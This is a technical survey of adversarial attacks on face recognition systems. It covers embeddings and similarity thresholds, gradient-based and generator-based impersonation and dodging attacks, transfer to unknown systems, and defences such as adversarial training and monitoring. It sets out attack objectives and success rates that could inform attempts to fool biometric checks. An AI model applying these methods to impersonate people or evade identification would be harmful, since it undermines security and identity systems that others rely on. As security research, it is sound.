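# Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition Embeddings and Similarity Scores, and the Monitoring Meant to Detect Them

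## How does a face recognition system decide that two photographs show the same person?

Face recognition automatically compares faces in images to establish who someone is. It unlocks phones, checks travellers against their passports, lets banks open accounts for customers they never meet, and helps police search hours of video for a suspect. In most current systems, a neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, a second step measures how close two lists are, and the system declares a match if they are close enough. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system give a wrong answer. The attacker may want to pass as somebody else or to go unrecognised, and may target the photograph, the numbers, or the rule that turns closeness into a decision. Defenders check cameras and user accounts for signs of fraud, and some also monitor the numbers.

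### From photograph to embedding

A camera at an airport gate captures a traveller's face, but also a collar, a wall and perhaps somebody else's shoulder, so the system first has to isolate the face. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) describe the usual sequence in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. A face detector draws a box around the face. Software crops the picture to that box and aligns it, shifting and rotating the face until the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. It then resizes the result to the dimensions that the recognition model requires. Alignment matters for accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, cite a rise from 98.87% to 99.63% for FaceNet, an early deep-learning model, when its developers added alignment, which removed about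 two thirds of the errors.

The recognition model maps the prepared face to an embedding, a vector often of 512 numbers. The information lies in the direction of the whole vector, and no single number represents a recognisable feature such as the width of the nose. Modern models scale every embedding to length 1, so each face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in 512-dimensional space. The new photograph from the gate is the probe. The system compares the probe's embedding with the template, the embedding it stored when the traveller enrolled.

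The comparison produces a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

To score two embeddings, the system multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. If embeddings had only three numbers, a template of (2, 1, 2) and a probe of (1, 2, 2) would give products of 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Each vector has length 3, so the score is 8/9, or 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. A stranger whose embedding is (2, −2, 1), also of length 3, scores 4/9 against the same template, or 0.44, an angle of about 64 degrees. With a threshold of 0.52, the system accepts the first probe and rejects the second, without using the photographs again.

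### Why images of one person land close together

The model has to learn to disregard the large differences in pose, lighting, expression and age between photographs of the same person. During training, developers show it many photographs of each of many people and give every person a centre, which is a direction on the sphere. Ordinary training rewards the model as long as an image lies closer to its own person's centre than to any other, so it can leave images only slightly closer to the right centre than to a wrong one. In *SphereFace*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) set a stricter aim for systems that must handle people absent from the training data: the largest distance between two images of one person should be smaller than the smallest distance between images of two different people. They acknowledged that few algorithms achieved this.

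Their remedy was an angular margin, and *ArcFace* (2018) uses a simple version of one, adding a fixed angle *m* to the angle between an image and its own person's centre. In the notation of *On Training Targets and Activation Functions for Deep Representation Learning* (2022), which applies the same method to voices, the quantity that training reduces for each image is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

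where θ*ᵧ* is the angle to the image's own centre, the θ*ⱼ* are the angles to everybody else's, and *s* is a scaling factor. With a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, an image 40 degrees from its centre counts as if it were 69 degrees away, and its cosine drops from 0.77 to about 0.36. The model can make up the loss only by pulling the image further in. Images of one person therefore end up in a tight cluster, with gaps between neighbours. A small demonstration in *ArcFace* used eight people, around 1,500 photographs of each, and embeddings of just two numbers: ordinary training left blurred borders between people, and the margin opened visible gaps. After training, developers discard the centres and keep the model, which then has to place faces it has never processed. That it usually places them well is an observed regularity, with no guarantee for images unlike those in the training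 data.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Systems use the comparison for verification or identification. In verification, which is one-to-one, the system checks a claim, such as a traveller's claim to be the holder of a passport, by comparing the probe with one template. In identification, which is one-to-many, the system compares the probe with every template in a gallery and returns the likely candidates. Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the airport gate as an example of verification and the search of a police database for a mark from a crime scene as an example of identification.

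The system can make two kinds of mistake. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. The scores of the two groups overlap, since a badly lit photograph of the right person can score lower than a good photograph of a lookalike. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. *Direct attacks using fake images in iris verification* (Ruiz-Albacete, Tome-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2008) measured this trade-off in a public iris recognition system. When the system was set to accept 5% of impostors, it rejected 6.19% of genuine users; when it was tightened to accept 0.1%, it rejected 12.71%. Current face models make far fewer errors, but setting their threshold still involves the same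 trade-off.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, estimated the thresholds at which four openly available face recognition models reach a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. The thresholds were 0.5195, 0.5216, 0.5422 and 0.5537, which correspond to angles of 56 to 59 degrees. Each threshold applies only to its own model, so a score of 0.53 would be a match for two of the four and a rejection for the other two.

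These are estimates, because the usual test sets contain too few pairs of strangers to measure so low a rate directly. Kim and colleagues drew 4,096 people at random from a large public collection of photographs, took one image of each, scored every pair, and averaged the result over 1,000 such draws. One draw gives about 8.4 million pairs, so the threshold for a rate of one in a million depends on the eight or so most similar pairs of strangers in it. The researchers warn that the collection may be unrepresentative, although at the higher error rates they could check directly, it often gave thresholds at least as strict as those of the standard test sets.

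A cosine of 0.52 may sound lax, but in 512 dimensions two directions chosen at random are nearly always close to right angles. If faces were spread evenly over the sphere, a threshold of about 0.21 would already hold false matches to one in a million. The measured thresholds are more than twice that, which suggests that the embeddings of real faces crowd into parts of the sphere. (Mislabelled photographs, with one person under two names, could account for some of the gap.)

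Commercial services often report a score on their own scale rather than the cosine itself. Amazon's Rekognition uses an unpublished formula to produce a confidence score between 0 and 100. Its default threshold is 80, but Kim and colleagues cite company guidance that recommends 99 for law enforcement.

What one in a million means in practice depends on the number of comparisons. In verification, a stranger who tries one passport has one chance in a million. Now let police search a gallery of one million people for someone who is not in it. The search makes a million comparisons, so it produces one false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

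$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. At an FMR of one in a thousand, the same search would return about a thousand wrong candidates. Independence is a convenient assumption, and real errors probably break it. Adler (2007), in *Biometric System Security*, describes an older taxonomy in which "lambs" are people whom others easily match and "wolves" are people who easily match others. One wolf can bring several false matches in a single search, which leaves fewer for everyone else: the average stays at one, but the chance that a typical search returns any falls below 63%. Attackers can also construct an artificial wolf, a "master face" made to match many templates.

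### The false match rate assumes that nobody is trying

Testers measure a published FMR by comparing photographs of different people, none of whom are trying to be mistaken for someone else, and counting the false matches. Adler calls this resistance to "zero-effort" attackers. The FMR does not measure how well the system resists someone who prepares an image to match a particular template.

In an iris recognition experiment, Ruiz-Albacete and colleagues printed photographs of enrolled users' irises on paper and held them up to the sensor. With the threshold set to accept only 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the system accepted 49% of the comparisons with prints. Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest cut accidental false accepts from 5% to 0.1%, but the prints' success rate fell only from 73% to 49%. These figures count only images in which the software found an iris, which it did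 in just 38% of the prints, so the attack as a whole was much weaker than 49% suggests. The system was also primitive by current standards. Strict thresholds still give little protection against this kind of attack on face recognition, because a copy of the victim's features lies near the victim's template.

### What attackers want and what they know

The embeddings that match a given template form a cap around it on the sphere, and the threshold sets the cap's width. An impersonation attack moves the attacker's embedding into another person's cap, and a dodging attack moves a person's embedding out of their own. (The international standard for attacks at the camera uses the terms "impostor" and "identity concealer" for the attackers, and Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation".) Adler points out that dodging is generally easier, because any large enough change will do, whereas an impersonator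 has to reach one particular region. Which attack matters depends on the use. Dodging is a serious concern for a police watch list, because a person on the list gains a great deal by not being matched, but it matters little for unlocking a phone, where there is not much to gain from failing to match.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a change to each pixel would move the embedding. The four models that Kim and colleagues measured are all public, so an operator who installs one of them unchanged gives attackers white-box access, although Kilany and Mahfouz consider such access unrealistic because designers rarely publish their parameters. A black-box attacker sees at most the outputs. Some systems return only a yes or a no, some return the similarity score, from which an attacker may be able to reconstruct a matching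 face, and a few return the embedding. An attacker who sees no outputs can still build the attack on their own model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target.

### Where attacks enter the pipeline

The usual classification of the points where a biometric system can be attacked goes back to Ratha, Connell and Bolle, whose 2001 work distinguished eight. Their paper *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (2001) looked for the weak links in biometric systems, using fingerprints as the example. Europol still uses the classification, and it fits face recognition systems with little adjustment.

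| Point | Place in the pipeline | What an attacker does there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera | Shows it a print, mask, screen or worn object |
| 2 | Link from camera to embedding model | Feeds in an image or video in place of the camera's signal |
| 3 | Embedding model | Replaces or tampers with the software |
| 4 | Link from model to comparison | Substitutes another probe embedding |
| 5 | Comparison and threshold | Overrides the score or the rule |
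| 6 | Template database | Copies, adds, alters or deletes templates |
| 7 | Link from database to comparison | Substitutes another template in transit |
| 8 | Link from comparison to the application | Overrides the decision |

An attack at point 1 is a presentation attack. It takes place outside the digital system and, as *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) notes, needs no access to the inner modules. An attack at point 2 is an injection attack. It bypasses the camera, so a camera check may never run.

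Adversarial images do not fit the scheme neatly. *Biometrics* (2021) assigns them to feature extraction, the stage at which the model computes the embedding. They take effect there, but the attacker does not have to alter the software at that stage. The altered face enters at point 1 or point 2, and the unmodified model computes a misleading embedding from it. An attacker can also target enrolment, which the eight points do not single out. Gomez-Barrero (2025), in *Impersonation Attacks on Biometric Recognition Systems*, adds the morphing attack, which combines two people's faces in one enrolment photograph so that both match the resulting template.

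### What a monitor inside the model can read

Model-level anomaly monitoring means watching a model's embeddings, internal values and scores for signs of attack. It differs from presentation attack detection, which checks for paper, screens and masks at the camera, and from account monitoring, which tracks logins and devices. The phrase is a working label, and the nearest established category is adversarial example detection, in which, as Kilany and Mahfouz describe it, developers train a classifier to tell real images from adversarial ones.

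A monitor can compare the intermediate values from each layer of the network with those that genuine faces usually produce. It can also examine the direction of the finished embedding, its length before scaling, and the similarity score. To test whether the score is stable, the operator can blur the probe slightly, or run it through a second model, and check whether it still matches. A monitor that stores earlier queries can also look for patterns across attempts. Kim and colleagues note that attacks which adjust each query based on earlier scores often leave structured traces that a provider can detect.

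Some attacks leave nothing unusual in any of these values. If an attacker overrides the decision at point 8, the model's calculations do not change. If an attacker replaces a stored template with their own at point 6, the monitor receives two ordinary embeddings and an ordinary high score, because the attacker's face matches the attacker's template.

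## How can a small change to a photograph move its embedding?

Developers train a recognition model by keeping the photographs fixed and adjusting the model's parameters until it produces the embeddings they want. A white-box attacker uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the photograph instead, leaving the parameters fixed. Software works backwards through the network to find how much the similarity score would rise or fall if each pixel value increased slightly. The attacker then changes every value a little, in whichever direction moves the score towards their goal.

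*Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) traces adversarial attacks to a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that changes too faint for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. Researchers developed most early attack methods on classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of categories, and later adapted them to faces.

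### Two objectives and a limit

Let *x* be the attacker's photograph, *x′* the altered version, *f* the model that turns a photograph into an embedding, and *t* a stored template. An impersonator looks for the altered photograph that scores highest against the victim's template:

$$\max_{x'}\ \cos\big(f(x'),\,t_{\text{victim}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

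Someone who wants to dodge looks for the lowest score against their own template, under the same limit:

$$\min_{x'}\ \cos\big(f(x'),\,t_{\text{own}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

Either attacker can stop once the score crosses the threshold. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a software library for testing face models against attacks, defines both objectives using the squared distance between embeddings. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, so reducing it is equivalent to raising the cosine.

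The pixel limit is ε. A colour photograph stores a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, each between 0 and 255, so a limit of 2 (often written 2/255) lets each value change by at most two levels. Some studies instead limit the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest hardly change. Both limits approximate the requirement that a person should not notice the change. An attacker can ignore them when uploading a photograph to a service where nobody looks at it.

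### Following the gradient

The gradient is the list of sensitivities, one for each pixel value. If the score responded to pixel changes in a straight line, the best use of the allowance would be to spend all of it on every value: up where the gradient is positive, down where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method. For impersonation it reads

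$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\cos(f(x),t_{\text{victim}})\big)$$

and for dodging the plus becomes a minus and the attacker's own template replaces the victim's. The whole attack takes one backward pass through the network.

In practice the response curves. As the photograph changes, so does the gradient, and a direction that helped at the start may stop helping halfway. The basic iterative method therefore takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each:

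$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\cos(f(x_k),t_{\text{victim}})\big)\Big)$$

The clip operation keeps every value within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the best-known variant, follows the same rule from a random starting point inside that limit, and Yang and colleagues found that the two methods perform about equally well. Taking repeated small steps lets an attack succeed with a smaller limit. To make a public ArcFace model reject a genuine pair, the single-step attack typically needed a limit of 1.97 levels, while an attack with 20 small steps needed 1.53.

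Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Instead of fixing the allowance and pushing the score as far as it will go, their method searches for the smallest change that succeeds. Yang and colleagues adapted it to faces, and with the cosine as the score and τ as the threshold, the impersonation version is

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|^2 + c\cdot\max\big(\tau-\cos(f(x'),t_{\text{victim}}),\,0\big)$$

The first term is the size of the change. The second is a penalty for falling short of the threshold. It drops to zero once the photograph matches, and from then on the software can improve the result only by shrinking the change. The constant *c* balances the two terms, and the software finds a good value for it by trying different ones. Under the limit on overall size, this method found smaller successful changes than the gradient sign methods on all 15 undefended models that Yang and colleagues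 tested. However, it needs more computation and tends to leave the altered face only just across the threshold.

### Why changes too small to see add up

Many face models take an image of 112 by 112 pixels, which holds 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. Rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the gradient of the score has an average size of 0.001 per value. (This figure is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement.) If each value moves by 2/255, or about 0.0078, in its helpful direction, the first-order shift in the score is

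$$37{,}632\times\frac{2}{255}\times 0.001\approx 0.30$$

The change to each pixel value adds less than 0.00001 to the similarity score, but all 37,632 contributions have the same sign, so they add up. A pair of strangers who scored 0.25 would score about 0.55, which is above three of the four one-in-a-million thresholds that Kim and colleagues estimated.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each value moved up or down by 2/255 at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the remainder would grow with the square root of the number of values. For equal gradients, the remainder is about 0.0015, roughly 200 times smaller than the aligned change. A model can therefore tolerate camera noise but still fail against an aligned pattern that is no stronger than that noise.

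Measured attacks need changes of about this size. For each of their 15 undefended models, Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest limit on pixel changes at which the iterated attack worked, and took the median over many pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set. The medians ranged from 0.77 to 1.41 levels out of 255 for impersonation and from 1.06 to 1.78 for dodging. The most accurate models were not notably harder to attack. Larger networks were harder to attack than the lightweight ones meant for phones, and the design of the network affected robustness more than the choice of training loss.

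Those thresholds were loose, however. Yang and colleagues set each one for the best accuracy on LFW, which gives a cosine of 0.28 for the public ArcFace model. A false match rate of one in a million requires 0.52 or more. If the score rises linearly with the size of the change, raising a stranger's score from near 0 to 0.52 would take a little under twice the change needed to reach 0.28, or about two levels, which would still be hard to see.

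Dodging is supposed to be the easier attack, and Yang and colleagues themselves call impersonation harder, but in their white-box tests impersonation needed the smaller change on 14 of the 15 models. The loose thresholds probably also explain this result. With a threshold of 0.28, impersonation only has to raise a stranger's score a little, while dodging has to lower a genuine pair's score a lot. A stricter threshold increases the rise needed for impersonation and reduces the drop needed for dodging.

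More recent work still finds this weakness. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) includes a white-box test that used 20 steps of PGD and limited the overall size of the change. The attack was untargeted, so it only had to break a match. At a limit of 0.75, it succeeded on 99.8% of images in each test set, LFW and FairFace. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image is 112 pixels square, a change of that size averages about one level in 255. At a limit of 0.25, success fell to 26.4% on LFW but only to 89.9% on FairFace. Caucasian faces make up more than three quarters of LFW but less than a quarter of FairFace. Public training sets also skew toward Caucasian faces, so the model's embeddings of FairFace images may have been less reliable even before the attack.

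### Edits that a person can see

An attacker can train a neural network to produce the perturbation instead of working on pixels directly. Kilany and Mahfouz describe one such network, AdvFaces. Training it requires the recognition model, but afterwards it can alter new photographs without using that model. It concentrates its changes around the eyes, nose and mouth, whereas the gradient sign methods spread theirs over the whole picture. Kilany and Mahfouz report a 97.22% success rate for AdvFaces in dodging.

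Other attacks make changes that are visible but look natural, such as a slightly older face or a turned head. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, built one called BoundStyle around StyleGAN3, an image generator that draws a face from a list of numbers known as a latent code. The attack first finds the code that reproduces the person's photograph, then nudges the code until the redrawn face no longer matches:

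$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\beta}\ \cos\Big(f\big(C(G(l+\delta))\big),\,f\big(C(x_e)\big)\Big)$$

Here *l* is the code, δ the nudge, *G* the generator, *C* the cropping and alignment, and *x*ₑ the enrolled photograph. The gradient now runs back through the recognition model, the cropping and the generator, but the procedure is otherwise the same as PGD. β limits how far the code may move, so that people still recognise the person.

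Shapira and colleagues also examined DiffPrivate, an earlier attack of this kind, and found that it relied partly on hidden pixel noise. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, sharply reduced the attack's success. They found no clear sign of such noise in BoundStyle.

### A wrong label is not yet a match

Carlini and Wagner's original objective uses the scores a classifier gives to each label, and the attack must push the score of one wrong label above all the others. Verification has no list of labels, so the altered face must come close to one template, regardless of its distance from other people's templates.

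Suppose that an altered photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with the victim's centre, 0.28 with the attacker's own and less with everyone else's. A classifier would label it as the victim, but a verification system with a threshold of 0.45 would reject it. Kilany and Mahfouz raise the same objection to the original fast gradient sign method, because it depends on label probabilities that a verification system does not produce.

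Sabour and colleagues proposed an objective that does without labels. In the notation of Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker takes a source image *I*ₛ and a guide image *I*_g, and looks for

$$I_\alpha=\arg\min_I\ \|\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|I-I_s\|_\infty<\delta$$

where φₖ(*I*) is the list of values that the network computes at layer *k*, and δ is the pixel limit. The altered image has to look like the source to a person while the network's internal values come as close as possible to those of the guide. If layer *k* is the final embedding, scaled to length 1, this is the impersonation objective again.

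Massoli and colleagues, whose main aim was to test a detector, compared the two approaches in December 2019. They used a recognition model that was then among the best and the VGGFace2 test set, which has about 340 photographs of each of 500 people. For the classifier attacks, they gave the model a new final layer that chose between the 500 people. For the feature-matching attack, they used the embeddings directly. The software kept altering a photograph until a nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns each face to the person with the closest average embedding, picked the intended victim. When each pixel could change by at most 5 levels, this attack succeeded in 95.6% of cases.

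They then tested the altered photographs on one-to-one verification. The threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.448, the equal-error point, where the false match and false non-match rates are equal.

| Targeted attack | Strangers' pairs above the threshold, before | After | Genuine pairs below the threshold, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching, limit 5 | 4.0% | 92.8% | 5.4% | 18.9% |
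| Feature matching, limit 10 | 4.4% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner on the classifier | 50.5% | 34.9% | 4.0% | 17.1% |

Feature matching turned nearly all pairs of strangers into matches. The higher limit made little difference, because the attack stopped as soon as the nearest-neighbour rule selected the victim. At that point, about 85% of the pixels had changed by no more than 5 levels.

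The Carlini-Wagner row is harder to interpret because it starts at 50.5%. At an equal-error threshold, only about 4% of strangers should match by accident, which suggests that the pairs in that row were unusual in some way. The row is therefore not enough to conclude that the attack pushes scores down. The untargeted version started at a more believable 8.0% and rose only to 9.3%. Together, the rows suggest only that an attack can reliably change a classifier's label without reliably producing a match.

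The feature-matching attack was far less successful at dodging. About four fifths of the altered photographs still matched the person they came from. A photograph can match both people because their caps, the regions within the match threshold of each template, overlap. The threshold cosine of 0.448 is an angle of 63 degrees, and two unrelated templates lie roughly at right angles. A face halfway between them is 45 degrees from each and scores 0.71 against both. An attack that only pulls a face towards the victim can stop in the overlap. Pushing the face directly away from the attacker's own template works better for dodging.

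The study is nearly seven years old, and its equal-error threshold, which lets in one stranger in 25, is far looser than a bank or a border agency would accept. A stricter threshold would have stopped some of these photographs, but perhaps not the attack. The software did not use the threshold as a target, and an attacker trying to meet a stricter one could have run it longer.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

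The most studied defence is to let the model practise. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model at every step of its training and teach it to place the altered images correctly:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f_w(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

For each photograph *x*ᵢ of person *y*ᵢ, the inner part finds the most damaging change ηᵢ within the pixel limit. The outer part then adjusts the parameters *w* to reduce the loss *L* on the altered images. Yang and colleagues used nine attack steps and a limit of 8 levels, so each training step took roughly ten passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. An operator who adopts the new model also has to recompute every stored template, because embeddings from different models are not comparable.

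The table compares the public ArcFace model with defended models from the same study. The two right-hand columns give the median pixel limit, in levels out of 255, at which the iterated attack succeeded.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered LFW pairs | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, no defence | 99.5% | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| JPEG compression before recognition | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 |
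| Adversarial training with PGD | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 |
| Adversarial training with the ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 |

Adversarial training forced the attacker to make changes six to ten times as large. It protected less well against an attack the models had not been trained on. When Yang and colleagues instead limited the overall size of the change and used the Carlini-Wagner method, the required change was only about three times that for the ordinary ArcFace model. JPEG compression did not reduce accuracy, but it gave no real protection against the Carlini-Wagner method.

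The adversarially trained model had an error rate of around 9% on unaltered photographs, against 0.5% for ArcFace. The models also differed in other ways, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap. LFW has equal numbers of pairs showing the same person and pairs showing two different people. If the errors divide evenly between them, a model with 91.3% accuracy accepts about one in eleven pairs of different people as a match, even without an attack.

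These results date from 2020, and better methods have appeared since, but adversarial training still reduces accuracy in neighbouring fields. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 adversarially trained classifiers of everyday objects and compared 184 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test, and only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a point. They also remained vulnerable to attack. In the largest group, with 98 models, a standard set of attacks at a limit of 8 levels reduced average accuracy to 53%.

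Place recognition works more like face recognition, because it identifies a street or a building by comparing embeddings. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) trained two existing models further and measured how often the top-ranked result was correct, with and without an attack. Plain adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.5 points on one model and 6.9 on the other within three passes through the data. The paper's own method reached 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack while losing less than 5 points of ordinary accuracy. Plain training eventually peaked higher, at 56.1% and 58.3%, but it overtook the new method only after losing 13 to 14 points. The size of the trade-off therefore depends partly on the training method. Whether the same method would work on faces remains unknown, and even a 5-point loss could be too much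 for a system that must keep false matches to one in a million.

Shapira and colleagues used a similar method for faces in 2026, further training existing recognition models on 52,269 pairs of photographs. The inputs were unaltered faces, to preserve ordinary accuracy, faces edited with a fast version of BoundStyle, and edited faces with added pixel noise. Robust accuracy, the share of decisions that stay correct under attack, rose by up to 28.6% against BoundStyle, while defences designed for other attacks added at most 6.0%. It rose by up to 46.3% against DiffPrivate, which was not used in training. These are the best results from a range of settings, and they are weak evidence about impersonation because the attacker was mainly trying to dodge recognition. The test sets were also small, with 216 genuine pairs from one collection and 156 from another, so a single pair shifts the result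 by about half a percentage point.

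## Do such attacks work on an unknown system or through a camera?

An attacker without the target model's parameters cannot calculate the gradient of its similarity score, so they often build the attack on a surrogate model instead. Attacking through a camera is harder still, because the attacker can change what is in front of the lens but cannot edit the pixels directly.

### Why an attack built on one model can fool another

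Developers of separate face models train on the same few public photo collections, use similar training losses and align faces in similar ways. For example, of the ten openly available models that Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested in *Adversarial Camouflage*, four were trained on the same collection, Glint360K. Such models probably rely on many of the same features, so a pixel change that raises the score in one tends to raise it in another. This explanation of why attacks transfer is plausible but unproven, and the overlap between models is only partial.

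In the earlier example, moving 37,632 pixel values by two levels each raised a score by 0.30. Suppose the attacker takes the directions from a surrogate, and they are right for the target at only 60% of the values. If all the values matter equally, the wrong 40% cancel two thirds of the gain from the rest, and the score rises by only 0.06. The attacker would need changes of ten levels for the same 0.30 rise. If the directions were right only half the time, the attack would do no better than random noise.

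Optimising for longer on one surrogate does not necessarily help. Croft and colleagues cite earlier work which found that iterative attacks overfit, because the later steps exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that the target does not share. The standard remedy is to attack several surrogates at once:

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(f_k(x'),\,f_k(v)\big)$$

Here *f*₁ to *f*_K are the surrogates and *v* is a photograph of the victim. The attacker does not have the stored template, so each surrogate computes a substitute from the photograph. Averaging keeps the directions that the surrogates share and partly cancels those peculiar to each. Huang et al. (2025), in *AdvFaceGAN*, chose surrogates that differed as much as possible. Near-identical models would share peculiarities that averaging would not remove.

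Attackers also vary the photograph at random before each step, for example by resizing, shifting or blurring it, so that the attack cannot depend on exact pixel positions. Another way to avoid fitting the attack to one model is to use an image generator. Because a generator mostly produces plausible faces, the attack tends to change features such as the jawline and the eyes, and adds less of the fine noise that affects only one surrogate.

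### Adversarial faces from an image generator

In June 2026, Ahmadieh and Karimian tested an impersonation attack of this kind in *Adv-TGD*. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, redraws the attacker's face, and software adjusts a small set of added parameters to raise the face's similarity to the victim above the surrogate models' thresholds. A separate term in the optimisation reduces the remaining similarity to the attacker. The software then blends the new face into the original photograph. In one test, each image took about 88 seconds on a single data-centre graphics card.

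The experiment used four recognition models. Each served in turn as the unknown target while the other three acted as surrogates. Ahmadieh and Karimian took 1,000 photographs of different people from each of the FFHQ and CelebA-HQ collections and divided each set among five victims. They set every target's threshold to give a false match rate of 1%. The table shows the percentage of photographs that matched the victim.

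| Unknown target | FFHQ, unaltered | FFHQ, attacked | CelebA-HQ, unaltered | CelebA-HQ, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 3.2 | 88.8 | 2.1 | 90.6 |
| IRSE50 | 2.2 | 94.6 | 5.6 | 94.8 |
| MobileFace | 4.9 | 95.4 | 13.6 | 96.2 |
| FaceNet | 2.1 | 63.4 | 0.8 | 63.4 |

The attack succeeded in 85.9% of cases on average, against 4.3% for unaltered photographs. The noise-based attack TI-DIM averaged 41.4% in the same comparison. Using a generator does not guarantee better transfer, however, since another noise-based method reached 69.6% and an earlier diffusion-based one reached 57.1%. FaceNet was the hardest target. It is the oldest of the four designs and its developers used a different kind of training loss, so it probably has the least in common with the surrogate models used to attack it.

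A false match rate of 1% is ten thousand times higher than one in a million, and the results do not show how many of the altered faces would pass a stricter threshold. The actual rate for these pairs also seems to be above 1%, since unaltered photographs matched 4.3% of the time overall and 13.6% for MobileFace on CelebA-HQ. There were only five victims, so one person whom others easily match could account for much of the excess. One such person would not explain a rise from 4% to 86%, but the possibility makes the exact figures less reliable.

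The attack may also succeed partly because the altered face looks like the victim's. The paper's images show the attacker's face taking on the victim's features as the optimisation proceeds. Ahmadieh and Karimian report a structural similarity of 0.981 between the original and altered photographs, where 1 means identical, but that score includes the background, which the attack leaves mostly unchanged.

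### When the steps before the model are unknown

Even an attacker who has the exact model can fail if the system prepares the photograph differently. Croft and colleagues built dodging attacks on the target's own ArcFace model and changed only the preparation. They applied three attacks to 3,000 photographs of 300 people and ran the results through pipelines with seven different face detectors. At least 99% of the altered photographs escaped a match when the attack and the pipeline used the same detector, but as few as 22% did when the detectors differed.

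Face detectors draw their boxes differently, so changing the detector changes the pattern's position and scale when it reaches the model. When the boxes largely overlapped, as they did for the detectors MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace, at least 98% of the altered photographs still evaded the system. Using a different resizing method made little difference.

The success rates understate how much changing the face detector affected the scores. Photographs that the LowKey attack had altered for MTCNN scored −0.58 on average against their originals in an MTCNN pipeline and 0.56 in a Dlib pipeline, yet 96% still avoided a match with Dlib. Each pipeline's threshold was set separately at a false match rate of 5%, and the Dlib threshold was presumably higher. An impersonation attack that lost as much of its intended effect on the score would probably fail.

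The altered pixels can also affect the face detector. When Croft and colleagues reran MTCNN on the altered photographs, the box moved slightly, and LowKey's average score rose from −0.58 to −0.30. Attackers can compensate by averaging over several detectors and resizing methods while they build the attack. Against a pipeline with the OpenCV detector, this raised the success rates of the three attacks from 66%, 69% and 84% to about 90% each. The researchers did not test an unknown pipeline together with an unknown model, so their results do not show how much less effective the attacks would be against both.

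### Results on commercial services

Tests on commercial systems are fewer and harder to interpret. Ahmadieh and Karimian submitted 100 pairs from each collection to Face++, a face recognition service, and plotted the confidence scores it returned, but they did not report how many passed a threshold. Huang et al. compared impersonation attacks on services from Face++, Aliyun and Tencent, and reported that their method succeeded more often than earlier ones.

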